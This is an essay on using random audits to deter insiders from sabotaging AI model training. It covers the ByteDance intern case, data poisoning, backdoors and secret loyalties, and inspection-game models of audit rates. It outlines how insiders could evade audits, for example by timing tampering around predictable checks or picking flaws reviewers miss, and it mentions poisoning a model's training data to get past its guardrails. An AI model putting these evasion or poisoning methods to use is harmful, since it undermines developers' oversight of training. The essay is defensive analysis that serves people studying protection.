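# Random audits as a deterrent to insider sabotage of AI model training

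## Who can tamper with model training, and what a random audit is

A random audit is a close examination of work chosen at random, so that nobody knows beforehand whose work will be examined. A company that trains AI models might check a random sample of its engineers' code changes or training data batches for signs of sabotage, which is deliberate tampering with training to make the model worse or to plant hidden behaviour in it. The audit may find tampering, but the larger hope is that insiders who know they could be audited will not tamper in the first place. Insiders are people with authorised access to a model's training code, data or infrastructure, including employees, contractors and the staff of outside firms that supply data.

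The best-documented case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously" interfering with model training, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the incident involved 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models, and caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models and commercial projects were unaffected. According to an internal notice of 5 November, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) described in July 2026, the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs.

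The intern denied it. People inside ByteDance told the same site that he blamed another intern and complained to the police of slander, and that the company sued because of these denials. According to TechNode, ByteDance asked a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that Chinese companies rarely sue an intern or seek this much money from one.

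The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected its demands for 8 million yuan and an apology. The company appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's article on the two sides' conflicting accounts, *投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the ruling, wrote that the intern also had to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). He says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of those wages plus some legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. His career continued after the affair, and by then investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company.

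He now admits the act but disputes its scale. In an October 2026 podcast, he said he had stopped a fellow intern's jobs by hand about five times in ten days, using a program that GPT helped him write. Former colleagues have circulated a document that names three witnesses and describes four months of disruption to two projects. 凤凰网 checked the witnesses' public coding profiles and thought they lent the document some credibility. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to the document's new claims.

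That document's account of how the tampering was discovered is useful for thinking about audits. From May to July 2024, training jobs on a video-generation project kept failing intermittently. The team could not tell whether the cause was the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. They reread logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the failures on other machines, and the intern sat in on the debugging meetings. On 30 July someone happened to notice odd edits on one machine to the code of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had been on it. The next day the team found a collection of what looked like code for disrupting training in the intern's personal directory. If the colleagues' account is right, skilled people searched for months without finding the cause, though they were not looking for a saboteur,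 and then a chance discovery and login records led the team to the intern within two days.

Some attacks are obvious without an audit. In September 2024 an engineer at another Beijing company, wanting space for private work, ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of a different department's files, including its models and their training data. Operations staff noticed the deletion, traced it to his computer and stopped it after it had run for more than 17 hours. He said it was a mistake, but prosecutors found chat messages about the private work, and he was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026) describes this as the city's first criminal case over damage to AI models. That penalty, for an obvious act, is far heavier than the ByteDance award. Random audits are meant for attacks that leave all the files in place but with something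 wrong in them.

### What an insider can do to a model

The ByteDance tampering made training fail. A saboteur can also aim for a model that trains well, passes its tests and carries something extra.

The usual way to tamper with training is data poisoning, placing material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A contractor who writes sample answers for a coding assistant could slip in some that recommend a software package with a known security flaw. In one experiment, just 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

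A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless a file contains a certain odd comment, in which case it adds a flaw that an attacker can use. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. A model with one might give a ministry good advice for months but steer it towards one supplier whenever a contract is at stake, without anyone entering a trigger phrase.

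Poisoning is a method that can produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) attribute the difference between these two results mainly to how capable the model is. A full secret loyalty requires a model that can plan and adapt on somebody's behalf. They judged that the models of the time could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

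The two of them use "model sabotage" only for attacks that degrade a model, and call the planting of behaviour "model subversion". For an auditor the split matters less, since anyone going through a suspicious code change has to look for both. It matters more for what happens if nobody audits. Banerjee and Aarne expect degraded performance to be fairly easy to detect, because developers can measure it with benchmarks, whereas a backdoor can lie dormant through every test. The ByteDance case complicates the first half of that. The team could see that something was wrong and still took months to learn that a person was behind it. (Bugs that someone plants in the training infrastructure, which is roughly what happened there, fall outside the scope of *AI Integrity*, though the report considers them quite plausible.)

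### Who can change what, from data to release

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, come out of four rough stages, and different people have their hands on each.

The first stage is data collection, in which the developer gathers trillions of words, mostly from the public web, along with code, books and licensed material. Engineers choose the sources and write the filters that remove junk. Some of the data comes from data vendors, which are outside firms that supply, label or write training data. An engineer can loosen a filter or add a source, and a vendor's employee can alter a file before the developer sees it. Outsiders can also tamper with the data at this stage. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put text into public code repositories on which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then trained. The text later let users get past the model's safety guardrails.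 Auditing staff will not deter such outsiders, because they have no job or contract to lose.

In pre-training the model learns to predict this text, in a run that uses many chips for weeks or months. Few people have access to the run itself, mainly the engineers who write the training code and the infrastructure staff who maintain the machines. They need not be senior, as the ByteDance case shows. They can change what data reaches the model and in what order, how the model is updated, or the copies of it that are saved during the run. Crude tampering with those copies is usually easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if someone sets some of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to zero, the zeros are visible, and that if someone adds random noise, the model's error departs sharply from the values logged during training. They worry more about someone training a poisoned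 model elsewhere and swapping it for the real one. To prevent this, they propose signing each saved copy cryptographically and checking the signature at every later step.

Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. It uses less data than pre-training, and much more of that data is made to order, such as sample answers, human ratings of the model's replies, and tasks with automatic scoring. Each contractor controls the answers and ratings they write. A manager at a vendor can alter whole batches. An engineer can change the scoring code or the mix of data, which affects all the contractors' work.

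Banerjee and Aarne think insiders have the greatest advantage in poisoning post-training data. Most of this data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually has to be an insider to reach it, though ratings from ordinary users are an exception. An insider can also read the filtering code and write poisoned examples that will pass, while someone poisoning the public web has to guess what will get through. They add that companies probably vet this data less strictly because they are less wary of their own staff than of strangers on the internet. This last point is conjecture, and they give no figures for it, but the first two hold regardless of how companies vet their data.

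The next stage is release, when staff test the finished model, somebody decides that it is good enough, and engineers copy it to the machines that serve the public. A tester can leave out a bad result, and an engineer can copy the wrong file. Executives matter most at this stage, though they can also influence all the earlier ones. As Banerjee and Aarne note, senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and put pressure on internal reviews. Junior engineers lack this authority, but they work on the training pipeline directly and draw less notice. A random audit is much better suited to junior engineers, because it does not constrain an executive who can cancel the draw or choose who carries out the audit.

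### Preventing, detecting and deterring

Prevention makes an act impossible, or at least difficult. If the ByteDance intern had been unable to log in to his colleague's machine, he could not have changed the code on it. Detection finds the act after it has happened, as the team eventually did. Deterrence means that a person who could commit the act decides against it because he expects to be caught and punished.

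The same measure can serve more than one of these purposes, but it may serve one well and another badly. A secret audit may detect sabotage, but it deters no one. If staff overestimate what an audit can catch, it may deter them for a while without ever finding anything. Deterrence is attractive against hidden behaviour because a backdoor is hard to find afterwards, and the model may be in wide use by the time anyone finds it. Deterrence is also the hardest of the three to observe. If a company audits for a year and finds no sabotage, perhaps nobody tried, or perhaps the auditors missed it.

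### How a random audit differs from other checks

Constant monitoring covers everything, but not in depth. Software records each login and code change and raises an alert when one fits a pattern. Insiders may learn the patterns, and Banerjee and Aarne list knowledge of monitoring gaps among insiders' advantages. A scheduled audit can go deeper, but everyone knows the date, so a saboteur can remove evidence the week before or wait until the week after. An audit prompted by suspicion, such as ByteDance's internal investigation, can go deeper still. But someone has to become suspicious first, and a well-made backdoor may never give anyone a reason to.

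A random audit can happen at any time and does not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. Suppose that a company accepts 1,000 changes to its training code in a month and picks 20 of them at random. Reviewers who had no part in those changes read each one line by line, ask the engineer to explain it, and compare the code the team approved with the code that ran. The other 980 get only the ordinary review. Every change has the same 2% chance of being audited, whoever wrote it, and the engineer learns that it was picked only after it has been accepted.

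A random audit can catch sabotage only in the things it samples. The altered PyTorch code at ByteDance sat on one machine and wasn't part of the team's normal development work, so an audit that sampled only submitted changes would have missed it. To have a chance of catching it, the company would have had to sample machines as well. The reviewers would also have needed login records and a clean copy of the library for comparison, so random audits depend on some of the same records that constant monitoring keeps. Because random audits select people whom nobody suspects, nearly all of those selected will be innocent. Training code contains many odd-looking fixes made in a hurry, and an auditor who mistakes one for sabotage raises a false alarm about a colleague.

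Even if auditors are excellent at finding tampering, the prospect of an audit might not deter insiders. It is unclear whether the 2% chance in the example would have stopped an intern with a grudge or an engineer paid by a foreign government. Deterrence is hard to measure at an AI company because few cases of sabotage are known, successful sabotage stays hidden, and people who decide against it leave nothing to count. Most of the field evidence on audits comes from settings outside AI where wrongdoing is common enough to measure.

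## How the chance of being caught enters an insider's decision

The theory behind audits also comes from outside AI, mostly from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but different gains and losses. Becker did not assume that people know the odds perfectly or calculate very quickly.

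An insider who is thinking of tampering with a training run faces a simple version of this choice. Suppose that he gains B if nobody catches him and loses L if somebody does, and that B and L cover everything he cares about, including money, his career and the pleasure of settling a grudge. Call his chance of getting caught q. On average, tampering then brings him

(1 − q)B − qL

Suppose an insider gains B if sabotage succeeds and loses L if he is caught, which happens with probability q. His expected payoff falls below zero, and he has no reason to go ahead, when q is greater than B/(B + L). If he would gain 1 or lose 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A larger bribe raises the threshold. Someone with 10 to gain and the same 4 to lose would go ahead unless his chance of being caught was above about 71%.

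The formula holds only if an insider who is caught loses what he hoped to gain. That is true of a bribe payable on delivery, but an engineer who wants to wreck another team's run may have done so before he is caught. In that case he keeps B even if he is caught, so the threshold becomes B/L, which is 25% with the same numbers.

In 1972 the economists Allingham and Sandmo applied Becker's approach to tax evasion. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that the tax office audits some returns and fines people for what they have hidden. He hides income until the tax saved by hiding a little more no longer makes up for the fine he would risk.

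### Audits that miss things

Rablen (2014), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, points out that auditors find everything in the standard version of this model. He separates the chance of an audit from its effectiveness, the share of the hidden income that auditors find. If auditors find 40% of the tax a cheat evaded and charge him twice what they find, he pays back only 80% of what he saved and comes out ahead even in a year when they audit him.

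A backdoor is closer to all or nothing, since auditors either notice it or they don't, and once they have found part of it they will search for the rest. In that case the two chances simply multiply. If a is the audit rate and d is the detection rate (the chance that an audit finds sabotage that is there), then

q = a × d

If auditors find 30% of the sabotage they examine, the company must audit more than two-thirds of the work to deter the insider with a 20% threshold. If they find only 15%, no audit rate is high enough, because auditing everything would still give him only a 15% chance of being caught. The chance of being caught, q, can never exceed the detection rate, d, however much the company audits. When d is 15%, auditing everything deters only people who would lose at least 5.7 times what they hope to gain.

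In the earlier example, a company audits 20 of its 1,000 monthly code changes. If d is 30%, an insider who slips in one bad change has a 0.6% chance of being caught. By this calculation, the audits deter him only if he stands to lose more than about 166 times what he would gain. That could be true of a senior engineer with a mild grievance, but it is much less likely for someone a foreign government is paying well.

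A company with a fixed budget also has to choose between many quick audits and fewer thorough ones. Rablen shows that a tax office trying to maximize revenue does more and shallower audits than would maximize declared income, partly because it collects fines from the people it catches. An AI company earns nothing from catching saboteurs, but a security team that reports its number of completed reviews to managers could also come to favor many shallow audits.

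Suppose the team has 100 reviewer-days a month for those 1,000 changes. If it spends a day on each change it picks and finds 5% of planted flaws, q is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If it spends five days on each and finds 30%, q is 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. The longer audits give a slightly higher q, but one-day audits would give 1% if they found 10% of the flaws. Rablen assumes that auditors find the easy things first, so each extra hour finds less than the last. This may be wrong for a well-hidden backdoor, where a reviewer might need several days to understand the code well enough to notice anything odd. Because q cannot exceed the detection rate, one-day audits that find 10% of flaws could never deter the insider with the 20% threshold, even if the company hired enough reviewers to audit every change.

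### Repeated audits and look-back audits

So far the insider has faced one audit draw. If his tampering stays in place and the company draws again every month, his chance of getting caught at some point over n rounds is

1 − (1 − ad)^n

Modest audit rates look much more promising over repeated rounds than in a single round. With d at 30%, the chance of being caught over twelve monthly rounds is about 17% at an audit rate of 5% and about 52% at an audit rate of 20%. A monthly audit rate of roughly 6% is enough to reach the 20% threshold within a year, whereas a single round would need a rate of 67%.

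But the formula often overstates the chance of being caught, because it assumes that the same tampering can be selected for audit every month. That might be true of a machine with altered software on it, but a code change can usually be selected only in the month when the team accepts it. At an audit rate of 20%, an insider who makes just one bad code change therefore has a 6% chance of being caught, not the 52% the formula gives.

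The formula also assumes that each audit is a fresh chance to spot the flaw. Suppose that auditors always recognise 30% of the kinds of flaw that insiders plant and never recognise the other 70%. The average detection rate is still 30%, but the chance of getting caught is about 28% after twelve rounds at an audit rate of 20%, and more rounds can never raise it above 30%. An insider who knows what reviewers tend to overlook, as someone who has reviewed code well might, can choose a flaw of that kind and run no risk. A company can partly avoid this problem by giving repeat audits to people who use different methods.

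Look-back audits put past changes back into the random draw, so an insider whose change was not selected in January could still have it selected in June or two years later. These audits depend on records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and tamper-proof logging is one of the infrastructure controls that Banerjee and Aarne call for.

This requires more audits. If the company keeps a year of changes, or 12,000, in the pool, 20 audits a month give each change about a 0.17% chance of selection every month. Over a year, that adds up to the same 2% as before. To give every change a 5% chance each month, the company would need 600 audits a month, thirty times as many.

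Look-back audits have two advantages even at the same total audit rate. First, auditors can return to old work with better tools. If they can find 15% of planted flaws today but 50% in two years, the cap on deterrence rises from 15% to at least 50% for work still on record, and an insider deciding today has to guess how good those tools will be. Second, once auditors catch someone, they can check everything else that person has touched, so a single audit can expose all ten flaws planted by someone who has tampered ten times.

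### Why the company cannot simply raise the penalty

If L were large enough, even a tiny chance of being caught would deter an insider. Becker made this argument for whole societies. Police and courts cost money, so if offenders care only about the average punishment, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more. In the extreme case, it should catch almost none of them and punish those it does catch enormously. Economists call this "hang 'em with probability zero", and Rablen notes that it is far from what governments do. Penalties have to look proportionate to the offence, and in one survey he cites, people ranked tax evasion as only slightly more serious than stealing a bicycle. Becker himself mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A manager might likewise hesitate to make a report that would ruin a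 colleague, especially since it could be a false alarm.

An employer can do little more than dismiss an insider and sue him. ByteDance did both, and the court awarded it a sixteenth of the damages it had asked for. Criminal punishment can be much heavier, as it was for the Beijing engineer who deleted another department's files, but his act was obvious and prosecutors had evidence against his claim that it was a mistake. A subtle flaw is harder to prosecute because it looks like a bug and the engineer who planted it had permission to edit the code. Laws against breaking into computers may not apply to someone with a valid login, and a prosecutor would have to prove that he planted the flaw on purpose.

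Data vendors' staff may have even less to lose. Someone in another country who is paid by the task to write training examples might lose one account and open another under a different name. If he would lose only as much by being caught as he hoped to gain, the threshold for deterring him is 50%. If he would lose a quarter as much, the threshold is 80%. Audits that find 30% of the sabotage in the work they check would not deter him in either case, even if they covered all his work.

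It may be easier to give people more to lose. An engineer who would forfeit company shares on dismissal has a larger L than one who earns only a salary, and this doesn't require a harsher law. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review for the US military's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme, provides some support for this. It reports that in workplaces, where people receive rewards as well as sanctions, the rewards tend to have the stronger effect.

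### Certainty, severity and speed

In the simple model, doubling q raises the expected punishment as much as doubling the punishment itself. Real offenders seem to respond more to q. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin cites a study by Hjalmarsson of young men in the United States who had just become old enough for the adult courts. On average they thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less. Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect for California's "three strikes" law. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, which is a modest effect for such a long sentence. In an earlier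 article for economists with the same main title, Nagin (2013) also found at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that were already long.

Becker and Nagin give different explanations for why the chance of punishment deters more than its size. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like risk. Halving the chance of punishment and doubling its size leaves the average punishment unchanged but makes the outcome more variable. A cautious person would find that less attractive, so anyone who finds it more attractive must like risk. Nagin emphasizes informal consequences, such as the contempt of friends and the loss of a career, which can begin with an arrest whatever the court later decides. Suppose that exposure alone is a loss of 3 to an insider and the formal penalty adds 1. Doubling his chance of getting caught doubles his expected loss, while doubling the formal penalty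 raises it by only a quarter. Nagin's explanation seems to fit engineers at leading AI companies better, because they work in a small field where people know one another, but it is less helpful for an anonymous contractor.

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the US National Institute of Justice, puts the finding more strongly. It calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But certainty deters only if being caught has an unpleasant consequence. In a field trial that Nagin describes, people who owed court fines paid them when they faced imminent and near-certain jail time, even a short stay. An audit that leads only to a private warning for the engineer would probably not have the same effect.

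A bigger problem with applying this evidence to audits is that most of it concerns visible police. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose less. Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly by being present, and he finds little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. An audit happens after the act, and insider sabotage is more like fraud than robbery. The research on crime therefore supports spending on detection over punishment, but it provides little evidence of how much a random audit would deter sabotage.

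Of the certainty, severity and speed of punishment, speed has the least certain effect. Tyler ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin thinks even the theory is ambiguous, because a person would always rather pay a fine later but might want to get a prison sentence over with. Few researchers have studied it. Delay is a practical concern for look-back audits because a contractor may have spent the money and left before anyone reopens his work.

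### Do insiders know the odds, and do they weigh them?

An insider acts on how likely he thinks he is to be caught, and he may be far wrong. Researchers disagree about how much enforcement shapes these beliefs. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people know legal punishments only imperfectly but are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them personally. *Arrested Development*, a critique of reviews by Apel and Nagin, cites several studies that looked for a link between actual and perceived risk and found none.

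An AI company can announce its audit rate but not its detection rate, which it doesn't know. Insiders will form their own view of the detection rate from the audits they see. Exaggerating the risk of being caught can deter people for a while. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving in which offences fell at first, then returned to their old level once the public realised that the risk was still low.

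People who know the odds of being caught may not use them. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Firms whose letters gave figures for audit probabilities and penalties paid about 7% more tax over the next year than firms that received an ordinary letter. The researchers varied the figures at random, so one firm might read that its chance of an audit was 8% and a similar firm might read 15%, but the size of the figures made no difference to how firms responded. In a separate group, firms facing a 50% chance of an audit behaved no differently from firms facing 25%. A later survey suggested that the letters had lowered firms' estimates of their audit risk, even though the firms paid more tax.

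Bérgolo and colleagues think the letters worked by frightening people into ignoring the probabilities. If insiders are similar, announcing random audits could deter more of them than a calculation from the odds would suggest, and raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% could add very little. Relying on this is risky, because the effect on tax was only half as large in the second year and no longer statistically significant, and the owner of a small firm has less reason to study the odds than someone planning to plant a backdoor. Tyler also cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour, which doesn't fit well with the Uruguayan results. If that estimate holds for insiders, audits with a detection rate below about 30% would barely deter anyone who judged the rate accurately.

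The last assumption is that the insider cares about the loss. The closest evidence comes from research on whether employees follow their company's security rules. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, which pools 25 such studies, found that rewards and punishments were fairly weakly linked to compliance and that attitudes, norms and beliefs were important. Those studies mostly cover ordinary compliance, though, and someone who shares a password is not much like a saboteur. Tyler finds that deterrence works on economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not on crimes that express a feeling or happen in the heat of the moment. The ByteDance intern fits neither group well. By the company's account he acted out of resentment, but he continued for two months, so he had plenty of time to think about getting caught.

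## Why selection should be unpredictable, and whom to select

An insider who has two months to think about getting caught can also use that time to learn when the audits happen. If a company inspects the software on its training machines on the first Monday of every quarter, an engineer can alter a library on the Tuesday, restore it just before the next inspection, and tamper for about twelve weeks without an inspection catching it. Better inspectors would not help, because they would only see the machines when the original library was in place.

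Insiders can also evade fixed rules for choosing which work to audit. If reviewers audit every fiftieth code change, an engineer can count the changes and submit his sabotage when no audit is due. If they audit every change longer than 500 lines, he can split a long change in two. A predictable audit works only when he controls neither the timing nor the form of the work it examines. A company that thoroughly reviewed every accepted change, using records nobody can alter, could announce the audit date years ahead, but few companies could afford such a review.

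Security staff can fall into patterns without meaning to. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their road checkpoints, so one in use one day would be out of use the next. An attacker needed to watch for only a day or two to learn the pattern. The paper also cites psychological research showing that people are bad at randomizing, so a manager who picks changes to audit "at random" from a list is probably not choosing randomly. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2022), economists have found that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. In some studies, random audits work better even when monitoring costs nothing.

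### Quotas that run out

Even a random schedule becomes predictable if insiders know how many audits are left. In the 1960s the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an arms inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts them. After the last visit, the other side can break the rules without being inspected. This was one of the first inspection games, which are game theory models of inspectors with limited resources and people with a reason to break the rules. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

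Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version in which the violator can strike several times for different rewards, as a thief of nuclear material might until he has enough for a bomb. His formulas show how much a fixed quota can weaken deterrence at an AI company. Suppose that the company inspects a machine in three months of the year, that an inspection always finds software altered that month, and that an insider would lose four times as much if caught as he would gain if not. Inspecting in three months out of twelve gives a 25% rate, above the 20% chance of being caught that would deter him. But even if the company spreads its inspections as well as possible, there is a 22% chance that it makes the third one before December, after which an insider who has kept count can tamper safely for the rest of the year.

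If the company instead held a separate draw each month with a 25% chance of an inspection, it would still average three inspections a year, and the insider would never have a safe month. Von Stengel similarly suggests that arms treaties could specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. The company's workload would be uneven, however, with no inspections at all in about 3% of years. A company that audits 20 of each month's 1,000 code changes can keep its quota if it selects all 20 after the month ends. If it picks a few changes a day until it reaches 20, some months will end with several days when nobody is at risk of an audit.

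Von Stengel shows that as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is convenient for auditors because a company doesn't know that number.

### The equilibrium between auditor and insider

The simplest inspection game has one insider and one code change, and it leaves out timing. The insider decides whether to tamper with the change and the company decides whether to audit it, neither knowing the other's choice. As before, the insider gains B if he gets away with it and loses L if the company catches him, and an audit finds sabotage with probability d. An audit costs the company c, and finding sabotage saves it D in damage.

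| | Company audits | Company does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider tampers** | He loses L with probability d and otherwise gains B. The company pays c and loses D if the audit misses the sabotage. | He gains B. The company loses D. |
| **Insider works honestly** | He gains nothing. The company pays c. | He gains nothing. The company pays nothing. |

If the certainty of an audit would deter the insider, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always audits, he works honestly and the company wastes money on audits. If it then stops auditing, he tampers, and it wants to audit again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the company audits at random and the insider tampers at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing its behaviour.

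For the insider, tampering must on average be worth exactly nothing, which happens when his chance of being caught, ad, equals the deterrence threshold of B/(B + L). The audit rate is therefore

a = B/((B + L)d)

With B at 1, L at 4 and d at 30%, it comes to two-thirds, as before.

For the company, the cost of an audit must equal the damage it averts on average. If the insider tampers with probability s, an audit averts s × d × D, so

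s = c/(dD)

If an audit costs $20,000, detection averts $100 million of damage and d is 30%, then s is $20,000 divided by $30 million, or about 0.07%. Because engineers don't decide at random whether to sabotage a change, s is better read as the share of changes that contain sabotage, here one in 1,500. A company that believes sabotage is rarer than that saves money by skipping the audit.

Detection may avert only a small part of the damage that sabotage causes. If auditors find a backdoor only after the model is in wide use, and so avert only $1 million in damage, s rises to nearly 7%. Late audits are worth less to the company, so the insider can tamper more often before audits are worth their cost.

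### Does a harsher penalty deter anyone?

The formula for s does not contain L, so if the company doubles what an insider stands to lose, the amount of sabotage in equilibrium stays the same and the company audits less. With the numbers above, raising L from 4 to 9 lowers the audit rate from 67% to 33%, while s remains at 0.07%. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990). In *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), he reports on two more complicated models, one in which neither side has complete information and another with more than two strategies. In both, harsher penalties again changed what the police did but did not change the amount of crime.

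Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that even when both sides choose at the same time, the result holds only if the policy options are discrete, such as auditing or not auditing, and the change in payoffs is small enough. In the audit game, raising L from 2 to 4 is too large a change. When L is 2 and d is 30%, an insider who knows he will be audited still comes out slightly ahead on average, so he tampers every time. Raising L to 4 cuts sabotage from 100% to 0.07%. A heavier penalty could therefore matter a great deal for a contractor with little to lose.

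*Does Punishment Matter?* revises Tsebelis's game using findings from mostly British studies. In the revised game, the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, but rewarding people who obey the law reduces offending more reliably. That fits Tyler's conclusion that rewards tend to work better than sanctions in workplaces.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that Tsebelis's result does not hold if the policy-maker moves first. This objection matters most for a company designing an audit programme, because an employer can move first by announcing its audit rate and sticking to it.

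### Committing to an audit rate

In the 1960s, the mathematician Michael Maschler analysed arms inspections in which the inspector publicly commits to a probability of inspecting and lets a random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide each time. The inspector uses essentially the same probability as in the equilibrium without this commitment, but the other side now obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. At exactly that probability, the other side has nothing to gain or lose by breaking the rules, so the inspector can raise it slightly if they might break them anyway.

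In the ordinary equilibrium, each change costs the company about $67,000 on average, whether or not it audits. If the company instead commits to auditing slightly more than two-thirds of changes, it pays about $13,000 per change for audits and suffers no sabotage. Both figures exaggerate the stakes because they unrealistically assume that a potential saboteur is behind every change. Commitment also makes the penalty, L, useful again. A company that raises L can promise fewer audits and still deter the same insider, or keep its audit rate and deter someone with more to gain.

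The promise is hard to keep because once nobody tampers, every audit comes back clean, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut them. Von Stengel points out that the inspector needs some way to commit to inspecting, because he would otherwise respond to good behaviour by not inspecting. A company could set aside the audit budget a year ahead, or have an outside firm run the random selection and report how many audits took place. If managers can quietly abandon the announced audits in a busy quarter, the situation is closer to the ordinary game, in which the inspector makes no binding commitment, and insiders are well placed to notice whether the audits are still happening.

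In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. In a security game, the defender commits to a random pattern of protection and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Police at the Los Angeles airport have used a program based on this idea, ARMOR, to place road checkpoints since August 2007, and a few months later they began using it to assign dog patrols. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker and for differences in what they could damage. In an example from Pita and colleagues, police can cover two of three roads, and two of the roads matter far more than the third. The program might put checkpoints on both important roads 70% of the time and pair each of them with the minor road 15% of the time. An attacker who knew these probabilities would still face an 85% chance of a checkpoint on whichever important road they chose.

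In the team's calculations, three dog units placed by ARMOR scored higher than six placed with equal probability across the terminals. The program maximizes the same score that the team used to compare the two methods, so it was bound to score higher, though not necessarily by that much. The field evidence is weaker. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

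Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint when they had special information. The program warned them if their changes strayed too far from its probabilities, because frequent manual changes can undo the randomization. An AI company would probably need some exceptions too, but if managers routinely excuse teams from audits in the week before a model's release, insiders will know to attempt sabotage that week.

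### Many people, few audits

The company may be unable to audit everyone often enough to deter tampering. Suppose 400 people can affect training, reviewers can manage 40 audits a month, and deterring tempted people takes an audit rate of 40%. (With d at 30%, that is the rate needed for people who would lose about seven times what they would gain.) If the company spreads its audits evenly, everyone has a 10% chance of an audit and nobody is deterred. If it audits only 100 people, they face a 40% rate and are deterred, but the other 300 face no audits.

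This works only if the 100 know they are in the group. If they think their chance of being audited is the same 10% as everyone else's, concentrating the audits deters nobody.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used drivers deciding whether to speed as a model for pupils deciding whether to study. He concluded that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover, because a small chance of a question on any given topic may not persuade them to study at all.

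*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) applies similar reasoning to policing. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 will unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend. Eye colour serves only to divide people by a trait that everyone can see and nobody can change.

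They prove that police who want to minimize crime never need more than two groups with different rates, no matter how people's temptations vary. But the lower rate doesn't have to be zero, and they criticize Lazear for assuming that it is. Suppose a 10% audit rate would deter half of the company's 400 people, and the other half would need a 40% rate. The company can now do 70 audits a month, and it doesn't know who is in which half.

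| How the company uses 70 audits | People left undeterred |
|---|---|
| 17.5% for all 400 | 200 |
| 40% for 175 people, none for the other 225 | 225 |
| 40% for 100 people, 10% for the other 300 | 150 |

With only 40 audits, the best plan for these same people would be to audit everyone at a rate of 10%, which would deter 200 of them. Concentrating the audits on 100 people would deter only those 100. Concentration helps when a moderate audit rate deters few more people than a low one, but a high rate deters many more. If each extra audit deters fewer people than the last, auditing everyone at the same rate is better.

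No AI company knows which of these situations it is in. Tyler cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30% has little effect, which favours concentrating audits, but the size of the stated audit risk made no difference in the Uruguayan tax letters, which favours spreading audits thinly. Field experiments on audit rates are the best available guide, although none involved saboteurs.

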